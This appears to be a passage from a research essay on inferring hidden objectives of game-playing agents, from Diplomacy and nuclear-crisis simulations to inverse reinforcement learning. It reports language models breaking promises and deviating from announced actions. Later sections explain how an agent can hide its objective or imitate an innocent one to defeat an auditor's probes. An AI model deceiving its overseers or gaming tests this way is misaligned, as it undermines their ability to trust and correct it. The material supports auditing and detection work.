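This definition deliberately includes honest promises that the speaker later abandons without saying so, since the listener has still acted on false information.

Two to four people played in each of 24 games, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The human players knew they might be talking to an AI. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Cicero won 20 of the games.

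The detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. But Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player, so the number of broken commitments per player was almost the same, averaging 1.3 per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

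The detector is also rough. Only about half of the commitments it flagged were really broken (precision 0.51), and it found 71% of all broken commitments (recall 0.71). It looked back only one message, and it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance if nobody had named a move.

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, and 7.1% of one another's. These suspicions were a poor guide to which messages were lies. Players marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected five of them. If the recipients had picked the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about three.

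Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and logged Cicero's plans too. They used these records to measure persuasion, but such records could also help distinguish a hidden plan from a changed one. If France promises to stay out of the Channel when it has already entered a plan to go there, a later change of mind doesn't explain the false promise. If France had planned to stay out but then went there, it probably changed its mind.

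### Scoring a proposal before anyone moves

A player at the table needs a warning before the orders are final. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, developed a method called CTRL-D, which uses Cicero's own estimates of how good a position is to ask whether an offer is too good to be true. It considers what would happen if either side acted differently:

1. Translate the message into a proposal. The proposer asks the recipient to give certain orders and promises certain orders of its own in return.
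2. Use Cicero to find the orders that the recipient would probably give if it ignored the request, and consider other orders that the proposer might give if it broke the promise.
3. Calculate three scores from Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future reward. Here $V_R$ is the estimate for the recipient and $V_P$ the estimate for the proposer, given what the recipient does and then what the proposer does:

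$$\text{Bait} = V_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{ignore}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{Switch} = V_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{accept}, \text{break})$$

$$\text{Edge} = V_P(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - V_P(\text{ignore}, \text{break})$$

4. Give these scores and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network, which decides whether the message is deceptive.

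Bait is how much the recipient gains by accepting, if the promise is sincere. Switch is how much the recipient loses if it accepts and the proposer breaks the promise. Edge is how much a proposer who intends to break the promise gains from the recipient accepting.

For example, suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises to leave Italy's territory alone. Italy's position is worth 0.20 if it ignores the request and Austria keeps its word, 0.26 if both cooperate, and 0.14 if Italy helps and Austria attacks. Bait is then 0.06 and Switch is 0.12. If Austria attacks and gets 0.18 with Italy's help but 0.10 without it, Edge is 0.08. The offer is tempting for Italy but dangerous to accept, and Austria would profit from breaking its promise.

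The network learned from human games in which players had marked their own lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 other messages from the same collection, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with an earlier neural network and with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model used in two ways. In one, Llama classified each message directly, using the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. In the other, it flagged a message if at least half of the proposed orders differed from those Cicero predicted.

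| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected translations | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Llama, judging directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. When Llama judged the messages directly, it caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, which is hardly better than the 8% expected from guessing.

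Of the 61 lies CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal it could translate into moves. These included false excuses and claims of loyalty, so better translation alone wouldn't catch them. Precision was also lower, at 0.727, on a much larger collection of games that included Cicero. Human reviewers checked the flagged messages in that collection against the sender's final orders, so an honest change of plan could count as deception.

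The only false alarm in the first test was a message in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The three scores measure the opportunity and incentive to deceive, which honest players often have too.

The scores also assume that every player wants what Cicero's value function measures. An auditor looking for an unusual objective could instead use them to find a player whose betrayals repeatedly lower its own expected reward. The experiments on CTRL-D didn't test this use.

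### Language models at the Diplomacy board

Cicero needed specialised training, but general-purpose language models can now play the full game from written instructions. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lets a model negotiate and give orders. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, picked out the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi K2 the largest (51.2%). These rates are far higher than those in the 2024 study, partly because the earlier figures were shares of all messages rather than of promises.

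The rates varied a great deal with the kind of promise:

| Share of promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Not to attack, and other defensive promises | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support a unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. Mistakes in writing orders could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and Duffy and colleagues found that models without special training often got support orders wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

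The difference between Kimi K2 and Gemini is harder to explain that way. Kimi K2 made more promises to join attacks, a kind of promise that every model often broke. But even with Gemini's mix of promises, it would have broken about 48% of them. Most of the gap comes from promises of neutrality and defence, where badly written orders are a less likely cause. Eight games per model is a small sample. When the researchers ran the judge, GPT-4o, three times on 50 messages, the verdicts agreed 84% of the time, which measures its consistency but not its accuracy.

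As in poker, instructions changed how the models played without changing the aim of the game. Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time at first, and 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the prompt to require aggressive play.

Some language-model players keep private diaries, which an observer can compare with their messages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes public guarantees that certain territories are safe, alongside a diary entry in which a player writes that it has "successfully managed all other powers" through truces and pacts. The entry openly describes manipulation as a way of winning, but gives no sign of any other goal.

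### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

In Diplomacy, someone has to decide which messages count as promises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, avoided this by having language models announce an intended action each turn and separately choose a real one, which could differ. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

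Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so on 50%. Claude's reliability depended on how severe its action was:

| Claude's action | Matched the signal | Milder than the signal | More severe than the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

On one turn, Claude announced nuclear posturing (175) but made a strategic nuclear threat (850). Payne concludes that it deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. The table alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Payne sorted the turns by the action Claude took. Severe actions would tend to exceed their signals even if the mismatches were random, since few signals could be more severe. An opponent would need to know how often each signal came before a severe action. Payne also quotes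 Claude's private reasoning, but there Claude explains why it went further than it expected its opponent to go and doesn't mention misleading anyone.

GPT-5.2's play changed sharply even though its assigned task stayed the same. In games without a deadline against the other two models, it was restrained and lost all four. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. An observer who had seen only the games without a deadline might have concluded that it valued peace above winning. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story, but a player that prefers to wait has an obvious reason to act when time is running out.

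Payne also added random accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and only the player whose action was changed knew about it. In the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a nuclear campaign at 725, but an accident raised it to all-out nuclear war. To its opponent, Gemini, GPT-5.2 would have seemed to break its word.

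## Choosing opponents that separate rival explanations

In the coin game, an auditor couldn't tell from even a million of Row's equilibrium moves whether x, the value Row places on a match on heads, is 1 or 9. The auditor can do far better by playing as Column. Suppose the auditor shows heads half the time whatever Row does, and Row responds by the logit rule with η = 1. Row then shows heads in 50% of rounds if x is 1 and in 98% if x is 9. If x is 9, the auditor needs about eight rounds, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of 9.

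More records of the original match-up would not help identify Row's objective, because Column's habits cancelled out Row's preference. To tell two objectives apart, an observer needs a probe, which is an opponent or situation where the two objectives lead to different moves.

### A second opponent for the coin game

If η is also unknown, a Column that shows heads half the time isn't enough. Against that Column, x = 9 with η = 1 and x = 5 with η = 2 both predict log-odds of 4. Now suppose Column shows heads 25% of the time. Row expects 0.25x from heads and 0.75 from tails, so

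$$\ln\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})} = \eta\,(0.25x - 0.75)$$

The first explanation now predicts log-odds of 1 × (2.25 − 0.75) = 1.5, and the second predicts 2 × (1.25 − 0.75) = 1.0. Row should show heads in 82% of rounds under the first and 73% under the second.

In principle, any second Column with a different habit lets the observer solve for both unknowns. But some Columns are much more useful than others. If x = 9 and η = 1 are the true values, the average number of rounds needed to reach odds of 100 to 1 is as follows:

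| Column shows heads | Row shows heads if x = 9, η = 1 | Row shows heads if x = 5, η = 2 | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 98.2% | 98.2% | No number is enough |
| 25% of the time | 82% | 73% | 223 |
| Never | 27% | 12% | 56 |
| Always | 99.988% | 99.995% | About 100,000 |

A Column that never shows heads works well because Row can't match on heads, so the log-odds don't depend on x and equal −η. A Column that always shows heads also makes the two predicted log-odds differ by 1, but Row hardly ever shows tails under either explanation, so the observer has almost no tails to count.

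Playing against the Column that never shows heads also distinguishes a Row that simply likes heads from one that wants to match, though the two looked the same earlier. With η at 1, a Row that gets 4.5 for showing heads whatever Column does would show heads 97% of the time, compared with 27% for the Row that wants to match. Two or three rounds are usually enough to tell them apart.

If the opponent has $n$ possible moves and the observer knows η but assumes nothing about the form of the payoffs, the observer needs to see the agent play $n$ opponents, none of whose move frequencies is a weighted combination of the others'. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always throw rock, always paper and always scissors would be enough. The player who always throws rock is enough to distinguish the usual payoffs from the earlier version with extra points for some ties, because an agent with the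 usual payoffs mostly answers with paper, while one with the altered payoffs answers with rock.

These calculations assume that Row knows how Column is playing. If Column shows heads 25% of the time but Row still expects 50%, Row will keep showing heads in 98% of rounds. An observer who solved the equations would then get η = −4, which is impossible, so the observer would at least know that something was wrong. To avoid this, the observer should tell the agent about the new opponent's habits or give it time to learn them.

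### What a single opponent can hide

Bergerault and colleagues study this problem in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower who knows that policy responds. The follower gives a logit response, and the leader wants to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy.

Their proof that one fixed policy may never be enough to tell followers apart amounts to another coin game. The leader shows heads half the time. One possible follower gets 0.75 when the coins match and 0.25 when they differ, and another gets the reverse. Both show heads half the time, so the leader can't tell them apart however long it watches. The difference matters if the leader gets 1 point whenever the follower shows heads, because it should then always show heads to a follower that wants to match and always show tails to one that wants to differ.

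With η at 1, the right choice makes the follower show heads 62% of the time, and the wrong one 38%. If the leader keeps showing heads half the time, the follower also shows heads half the time. Any choice leaves the leader at least 12 percentage points short of the best result against one of the two followers. Bergerault and colleagues construct a similar pair for every other fixed policy the leader might use.

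Varying the policy removes this obstacle, but learning still takes time. Suppose the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the leader has $K$ interactions to learn from, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest payoff the leader can win or lose. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in some games, every method has an expected shortfall of at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

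for some follower, provided that $d$ is at least 32 and $K$ at least $4d$. In the game they use for the proof, the leader has $d$ moves, and the follower slightly prefers one response when the leader plays one particular move. The leader doesn't know which move matters, and if it spreads its attempts over all of them, it gets too few responses to each to detect so slight a preference.

With 32 features and 3,200 interactions, the bound is only about 0.2% of $R_{\max}$, so it doesn't rule out good results. But greater accuracy requires many more interactions, since halving the bound takes four times as many.

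### Picking the next policy

The method that Bergerault and colleagues propose chooses each policy by how much the follower's response should reveal:

1. Play a mixture of policies, worked out in advance, that provides some information about every weight the follower's choices can reveal.
2. Find the weights $\hat w$ that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. For each policy μ that the leader could play next, calculate how much a response would reveal about the weights. If $\psi_\mu(b)$ lists the average features of response $b$ under that policy, this is the Fisher information:

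$$I_\mu(\hat w) = \eta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{b}\left[\psi_\mu(b)\right]$$

4. Let $G$ be the information collected so far, and play the policy with the largest value of $\mathrm{Trace}(G^{-1} I_\mu)$. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ gives more credit for information about whatever the leader knows least about.
5. Observe the response, update the estimate and return to step 3. When the interactions run out, play the policy that would be best if the final estimate were correct.

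The covariance in step 3 is small when the follower nearly always gives the same response, which is why the Column that always shows heads was a poor probe. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method's shortfall shrinks with $K$ at the same rate as the lower bound. The proof requires a first step whose length grows exponentially with η and the size of the weights, but in the main experiment, running this step for 50 rounds made little difference compared with skipping it.

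That experiment used data on elephant movements to simulate Lobéké National Park in Cameroon as a 5-by-5 grid with 23 accessible places. A ranger chooses how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher who knows these frequencies picks one of the places as a target. The features are the target's value, the share of the target that the patrol covers, and the product of the two. The poacher's true weights on these features were 1, 0 and −2/3, so full coverage removed two-thirds of a target's value. Bergerault and colleagues set η to about 2.165 and compared methods after up to 1,600 poacher choices, repeating each test 50 times.

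The researchers compared the active method with five others. In two, the ranger picked its policy at random, either once or afresh each round. The other three learned from a ranger that was already playing an optimal or equilibrium policy. This gave them a large advantage, because finding such a policy normally requires knowing the poacher's reward. When the ranger's aim was to keep the poacher's reward low, the active method did about as well as the best of the five. It had a clearer advantage when the researchers reused each estimate of the poacher's reward, with no further observations, to plan patrols for ten new ranger objectives that prioritized different parts of the park.

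Choosing the leader's policy carefully matters most when few policies are informative. Bergerault and colleagues used an artificial game in which the follower's reward affected its choices only if the leader played one particular move. The active method learned the reward quickly, while random choice was much slower, and the gap widened as they added uninformative moves.

In all these tests, the simulated followers chose exactly as the logit model predicts, and the method was given η and the relevant features. Each interaction was a single decision. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with many successive moves as an open problem, so the method doesn't yet apply to a whole game of StarCraft or Diplomacy.

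### Changing a single agent's environment

Researchers had already found that varying the environment helps identify the reward of an agent acting alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, that it sometimes passes on the way. An experimenter can find out which by adding walls. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, it must value y too.

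An experimenter who can set any consequences for the agent's actions needs few environments to infer its objective. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first pairs off the possible situations and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. The chosen situations are paired again until only the best remains, and a similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble on the best or the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Because one environment can include many comparisons, about 21 environments are enough to estimate how much the agent values each of 100 situations, to within 1% of the range between best and worst.

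This assumes that the agent always plays perfectly and that the experimenter sees its whole policy. It also leaves the ambiguities about scale and constant rewards. Amin and Singh concede that complete control over the environment is unrealistic. For an experimenter with a limited choice of environments, they recommend picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus, of known weight λ, for varied behaviour. If $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to $s'$, the rewards that fit its policy π in one environment are

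$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $v$ can be any function, so the observer is missing one number for every situation. A second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own unknown function. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives one equation for every combination of situation and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

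A different discount rate can also separate rival explanations. The 10 points for taking the hill made no difference to the war-game bot's play only because the bot didn't discount their later loss. If it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per turn and holds the hill for ten turns, it gains 10 points now, and the later loss is worth only about 3.5. It should then go out of its way to take the hill, whereas a bot that just wants to win wouldn't. But an observer can seldom change how an agent discounts the future, so a new environment is usually more practical.

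*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments can still fail to identify the reward when different potential shaping in each can produce the same altered reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a rank condition that an observer can check in advance, like the one for zero-sum games. With $|S|$ situations, the equations must have rank $2|S|-1$. In a grid of 100 squares, watching an agent whose moves went astray with probability 0.2 and then one with probability 0.4 was enough. Cao and colleagues add that if the equations only just meet the condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

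Observing an agent in more environments won't reveal its preferences about things that change independently of it, such as the wind. Similarly, a poker program that valued being dealt aces for their own sake would play like one that didn't. These preferences don't affect predictions of behaviour, though. Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the full reward in a grid with wind, but observing agents under four wind patterns gave them enough information to predict the best policy under other patterns. They also prove that if observing the agent in a new environment couldn't narrow the set of feasible rewards any further, every reward in that set already predicts the right behaviour there.

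### Testing an inferred objective

One way to test an inferred objective is to hold out part of the record and try to predict it. This catches a bad behavioural model or an estimate fitted to chance patterns. But both explanations of Row's play would pass if the held-out rounds were played against the Column that shows heads half the time.

A harder test is to predict Row's play against an opponent that wasn't used in the estimate. Suppose Row shows heads in 780 of 1,000 rounds against the 25% Column. Neither explanation fits well, but x = 6.4 with η = 1.5 fits both records. With two unknowns and two opponents, some pair of values will often fit even if the model is wrong. This pair predicts that Row will show heads about 19% of the time against a Column that never shows heads. If Row shows heads half the time instead, the payoff table or the logit model must be wrong.

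In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) infer each player's reward separately while keeping the other players' policies fixed. They prove that the observed play is then an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards. In single-round games, the play that these rewards produce also meets the standard of Waugh and colleagues, which means that under any possible reward it has at most slightly more regret than the observed play.

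The inferred rewards can still misrepresent the game. Fu and colleagues used Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 1. Both lose 10 if both go straight, and both get 0 if both swerve. The method was given a record in which the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. It produced rewards under which the first driver simply prefers swerving and the second prefers going straight. These rewards fit the record perfectly, but they describe a cooperative game instead of a conflict. Against a new driver who always swerves, the real first driver would gain by going straight, while a driver with the inferred reward would still swerve.

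Fu and colleagues suggest two remedies: watching the same agent play different opponents, or restricting the possible rewards until only one fits. Auctions suit the second approach. A bidder's payoff is usually the value it places on the item minus the price, so the observer only has to infer the value. Under mild assumptions, an observer with unlimited equilibrium bids can determine this value exactly in several common types of auction.

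They tested this in a simulated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. After inferring one bidder's reward from play against three rivals, they lowered the average value that each rival placed on the item by 1 and let the rivals adapt. The bidder's average payoffs were:

| How the bidder chose its bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Using its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
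| Using the inferred value of the item | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Copying its original bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Using a reward inferred by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |

Against the new rivals, the bidder earned 99% of what it could earn with its true reward when it used the inferred value. With the neural network's reward, it earned only 79%, no better than copying the old bids. The network could represent many more rewards, so more incorrect ones were consistent with the original auction.

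The accurate result depended on assuming that the bidder wants the item at a low price. A bidder that also wanted to make its rivals pay more would violate that assumption, and the method would represent its whole objective as a value for the item. An auditor looking for a hidden aim has to allow for such rewards, and so still needs varied opponents.

### When probing is impractical

An observer can't add opponents to a match that is already over. With a deployed agent, the observer usually lacks access or can't run the test without some loss. The observer may have no control over whom a trading agent deals with, and an offer designed to be informative may lose real money. A ranger who patrols an unimportant area to see how poachers respond leaves animals elsewhere unprotected. Some agents keep learning, so their objectives or skill may change between probes. A language model may respond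 to signs that it is being tested.

If the developer can provide a copy of the agent, the observer can run the probes in private games. The copy needs the same instructions, memory and tools as the deployed agent, since any of these could change how it plays.

An observer who can't choose the agent's opponents has to rely on variation already in the record. Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent in a changing environment can provide the same information as several agents in different environments, if its reward stays the same and it adapts to the changes. An observer could therefore group a poker program's hands by opponent and check whether the combined equations identify the weights. Ten strong opponents may reveal little more than one, because players close to the same equilibrium give nearly the same equations. A few weak opponents with unusual habits would probably reveal more.

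## Allowing for an agent that hides its objective

The coin-game probe, in which Column shows heads half the time, works only if Row plays for points and doesn't care what the auditor concludes. A Row that values a match on heads at 9 but knows about the test can show heads in half of the rounds, just as a Row that values it at 1 would, and the auditor then can't tell the two apart, however many rounds are played.

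The simulated poacher in the earlier patrol experiment had a similar opportunity, but it responded honestly even though its choices helped the ranger. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that a follower who knows the leader is gathering information has an incentive to imitate another type of follower. A poacher who wants the animals in the north could pretend to target the south so that the ranger patrols there.

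An observer who allows for the possibility that an agent is hiding its objective has to estimate how probable each move would be if the agent had the suspected objective and wanted to hide it. Otherwise, the observer will count every innocent-looking move as evidence that the agent doesn't have that objective.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that extrapolating from an agent's past moves can also lead to steady losses. In one of the paper's games, restated here with a coin, a guesser predicts which side an agent will show. The guesser wins a point from the agent if right and loses one if wrong, or can sit out for a tiny sure gain. An agent that announced a fixed policy and kept to it would win nothing on average. But if the guesser always makes the choice that would have done best against the agent's past moves, the agent can alternate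 between heads and tails. Whenever one side is ahead in the count, the guesser bets on it and the agent shows the other, so the agent wins a point about every other round for as long as they play. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that such deception gains nothing in some games, for example when the opponent has a move that is best whatever the agent does.

### When an agent should ignore what it knows

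Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out in the 1960s how much an informed player should give away. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out their model. Chance picks one of two zero-sum games, and two players repeat that game many times. Only the agent knows which game it is. Both players see every move, but the opponent doesn't see the payoffs. In one example, the two games are equally likely and the agent's payoffs are as follows:

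| | Game A, opponent plays left | Game A, opponent plays right | Game B, opponent plays left | Game B, opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they played only once, the agent should play top in game A and bottom in game B, which earns half a point on average. Over many rounds this is a poor policy, because the opponent learns from the first move which game they are playing. From then on the opponent plays right in game A or left in game B, and the agent never scores again.

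The agent does better by ignoring what it knows and choosing top or bottom with equal probability in every round. This earns 1/4 of a point per round whatever the opponent does, and Aumann and Maschler proved that no policy guarantees more in the long run. Such play is called non-revealing because it is the same whichever objective the agent has. Every move has a likelihood ratio of one, so an observer who starts with even odds still has even odds after a million rounds.

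To state the general rule, let $p$ be the opponent's probability that the game is A, and let $u(p)$ be what the agent can guarantee per round by non-revealing play at that belief. In the example, $u(p) = p(1-p)$. An informative move shifts the belief to one of several new values $p_s$, with probabilities $\lambda_s$. By Bayes' rule, the new values must average out to the old one. The most the agent can guarantee in the long run is

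$$\max \sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s = p$$

The agent should reveal something only if non-revealing play would earn more, on average, at the new beliefs than at the present one. In the example, $p(1-p)$ is highest at even odds, so any shift in belief away from even odds costs the agent money.

The agent does better by revealing its objective when the opponent can't make much use of the information. Suppose the agent instead loses 1 at bottom-right in game A and at top-left in game B, and every other payoff is 0. If it plays top in game A and bottom in game B, it never loses, even after the opponent has worked out which game they are playing. If it hid its objective, it would lose 1/4 of a point per round on average.

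An agent sometimes does best by revealing part of the truth. In another of Renault's examples, the agent earns 0 in the long run whether it hides its objective completely or reveals it completely, but it can earn 1 per round by choosing a row at the start and never changing it. It picks top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. An observer who starts at 50% for game A and sees top should move to 75% and stay there, because the later moves only repeat the first. An observer who treated each move as new evidence would soon be certain, and would be wrong a quarter of the time.

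Secrecy is worth less as the end approaches, and in the last round the agent should use what it knows because it has nothing left to protect. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this with 33 pairs of people playing the game in the table, with payoffs ten times as large. In games of five rounds, an ideal player would favour neither row, or only very slightly, until the last. The informed players chose the row that suited their game 58% of the time in the first round, 71% in the second, 74% in the third, 85% in the fourth and 98% in the fifth. They held back early on, but less than an ideal player would. A single move in the fourth round was enough to multiply the odds of the right game by almost six.

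### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies the same theory to games in which the situation changes from round to round. The players are an attacker and a defender of a computer network. The attacker has an intent θ, such as stealing payment details or disrupting machinery. The defender knows the possible intents and how likely each one is, but not which one the attacker has. Both players see every move, but neither sees the rewards during play. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

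The method treats the defender's belief $b$ as part of the state of the game, along with the situation $s$. After each move $a$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$, using how probable the move is for each intent under the attacker's policy $\pi_A$. The value of the game to the attacker is then

$$v(s,b) = \max_{\pi_A} \min_{\pi_D} \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,d,s';\theta) + \gamma\, v(s', b')\right]$$

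where $d$ is the defender's move, $\pi_D$ is its policy and $s'$ is the next situation. The first term is what the attacker earns now, and the second includes the future cost of whatever its move gives away. A computer can start with any guess for $v$ and apply the formula repeatedly, and the error shrinks each time. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, Zhang and colleagues calculate the values at a limited set of them and interpolate.

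The defender can't use this formula directly because updating the belief requires the attacker's policy, which the defender doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the defender's policy from a second, related game. In that game, the defender keeps one number for each possible intent and updates these numbers using only the moves and situations it sees.

Renault describes a method for Aumann and Maschler's model that a defender can use without a belief. In the example with the table, the opponent keeps two running averages, one of what the agent would have earned if the game were A and one for B. It then chooses its moves to bring both down to 1/4 or less. This limits its losses in either game, which may be enough for a defender. But the opponent may never find out which game it is playing, so the method isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know the objective.

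Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of learning during play with a thief who visits a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds. A guard protects one of the two, which halves the thief's expected gain there. The thief now values the museum at 2/3 and the gallery at 1/3, the reverse of its old preferences. A guard who relies on old records protects the gallery twice, and the thief gets 2/3 from the museum each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard with no prior view tosses a coin in the first round, sees the thief choose the museum, and protects it in the second. The thief then expects 1/2 from the first round and 1/3 from the second, or 5/6 in total.

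This thief doesn't try to mislead the guard, although it could gain by doing so. If the guard assumes the first visit shows the thief's true preference, the thief can visit the gallery first, for an expected 1/4, and then collect 2/3 from the unprotected museum, for a total of 11/12. A guard who knows the thief's policy and initially thinks both preferences equally likely can limit the thief to 7/8. The thief earns this by choosing its first target at random, so the guard learns nothing about its preference from the first visit.

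The main simulation used random networks with 6 to 10 conditions for an attacker to achieve, such as gaining access to a particular machine. There were 20 networks of each size and ten possible intents. Each step of an attack succeeded with probability 0.8 unless the defender blocked it. Zhang and colleagues compared their defender with one based on ordinary multi-agent IRL, which inferred an intent from past attacks and played the equilibrium for that intent. The attacker received less reward on average against their defender. Zhang and colleagues believe this is because an attacker eventually has to stop deceiving and pursue its real goal.

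The attacker's intent in the old data generally differed from its current one, so the rival method started with the wrong intent. The comparison is good evidence that old data is misleading when intents change, but weaker evidence about inferring intent, because it measured the attacker's reward rather than how often the defender identified the intent.

### What imitation costs

An agent that imitates an innocent one gives up whatever its own objective would have gained from acting differently. Suppose this costs $c$ per round for $n$ rounds, after which the agent can collect a prize $V$ that it would otherwise lose. If it discounts each round of delay by a factor δ, imitation pays only if

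$$\delta^n V > c\left(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{n-1}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad V > c\,\frac{\delta^{-n} - 1}{1 - \delta}$$

At a cost of 1 per round for 20 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, the total cost is worth 12.8 at the start, and each point of the prize is worth 0.358. The prize must therefore exceed about 36. The smallest prize that justifies imitation depends heavily on the length of the test and on the agent's patience:

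| Rounds of imitation | No discounting | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 240 |
| 100 | 100 | 173 | 3,358 |

If the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the opportunity will ever come, every figure is ten times as large.

The calculation implies that a test is informative when the innocent move scores poorly under the suspected objective. If both objectives favour the same move, the agent loses nothing by imitating an innocent one, and the auditor learns nothing. In the original coin game, a Row with x = 9 is indifferent between heads and tails at equilibrium, so it loses nothing by playing like a Row with x = 1. When the auditor plays Column and shows heads half the time, Row loses about 1.9 points per round by the same imitation. Over 20 rounds with δ at 0.95, the later prize would have to exceed about 69 points for imitation to be worthwhile.

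The best probe for an honest agent may not be the best one for an agent that hides its objective. If Column always shows heads, the auditor needs about 15 rounds instead of eight to identify an honest Row with x = 9. But if that Row imitates one with x = 1, it now loses about 2.4 points per round, because it must show tails 27% of the time and gives up a guaranteed 9 points each time it does.

An agent that passes such a test may have no hidden objective, or it may expect a later gain that outweighs what it gave up to pass. The auditor should therefore ask whether the agent could expect such a gain. For example, a purchasing agent suspected of favouring one supplier might turn down that supplier's overpriced bids on 20 small orders if a very large contract is coming.

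Imitation is also harder to keep up when others see the agent's behaviour imperfectly. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that, under such noisy monitoring, an agent can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it wouldn't choose if others knew its objective. Small lapses are tempting because each is hard to detect, but the evidence from them accumulates. The result doesn't help with Aumann and Maschler's agent, which isn't tempted to lapse because hiding is its best long-run policy. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) notes that when different types play alike in equilibrium, observers may never learn the agent's type, although they can predict its moves precisely.

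### How closely AI agents resemble these players

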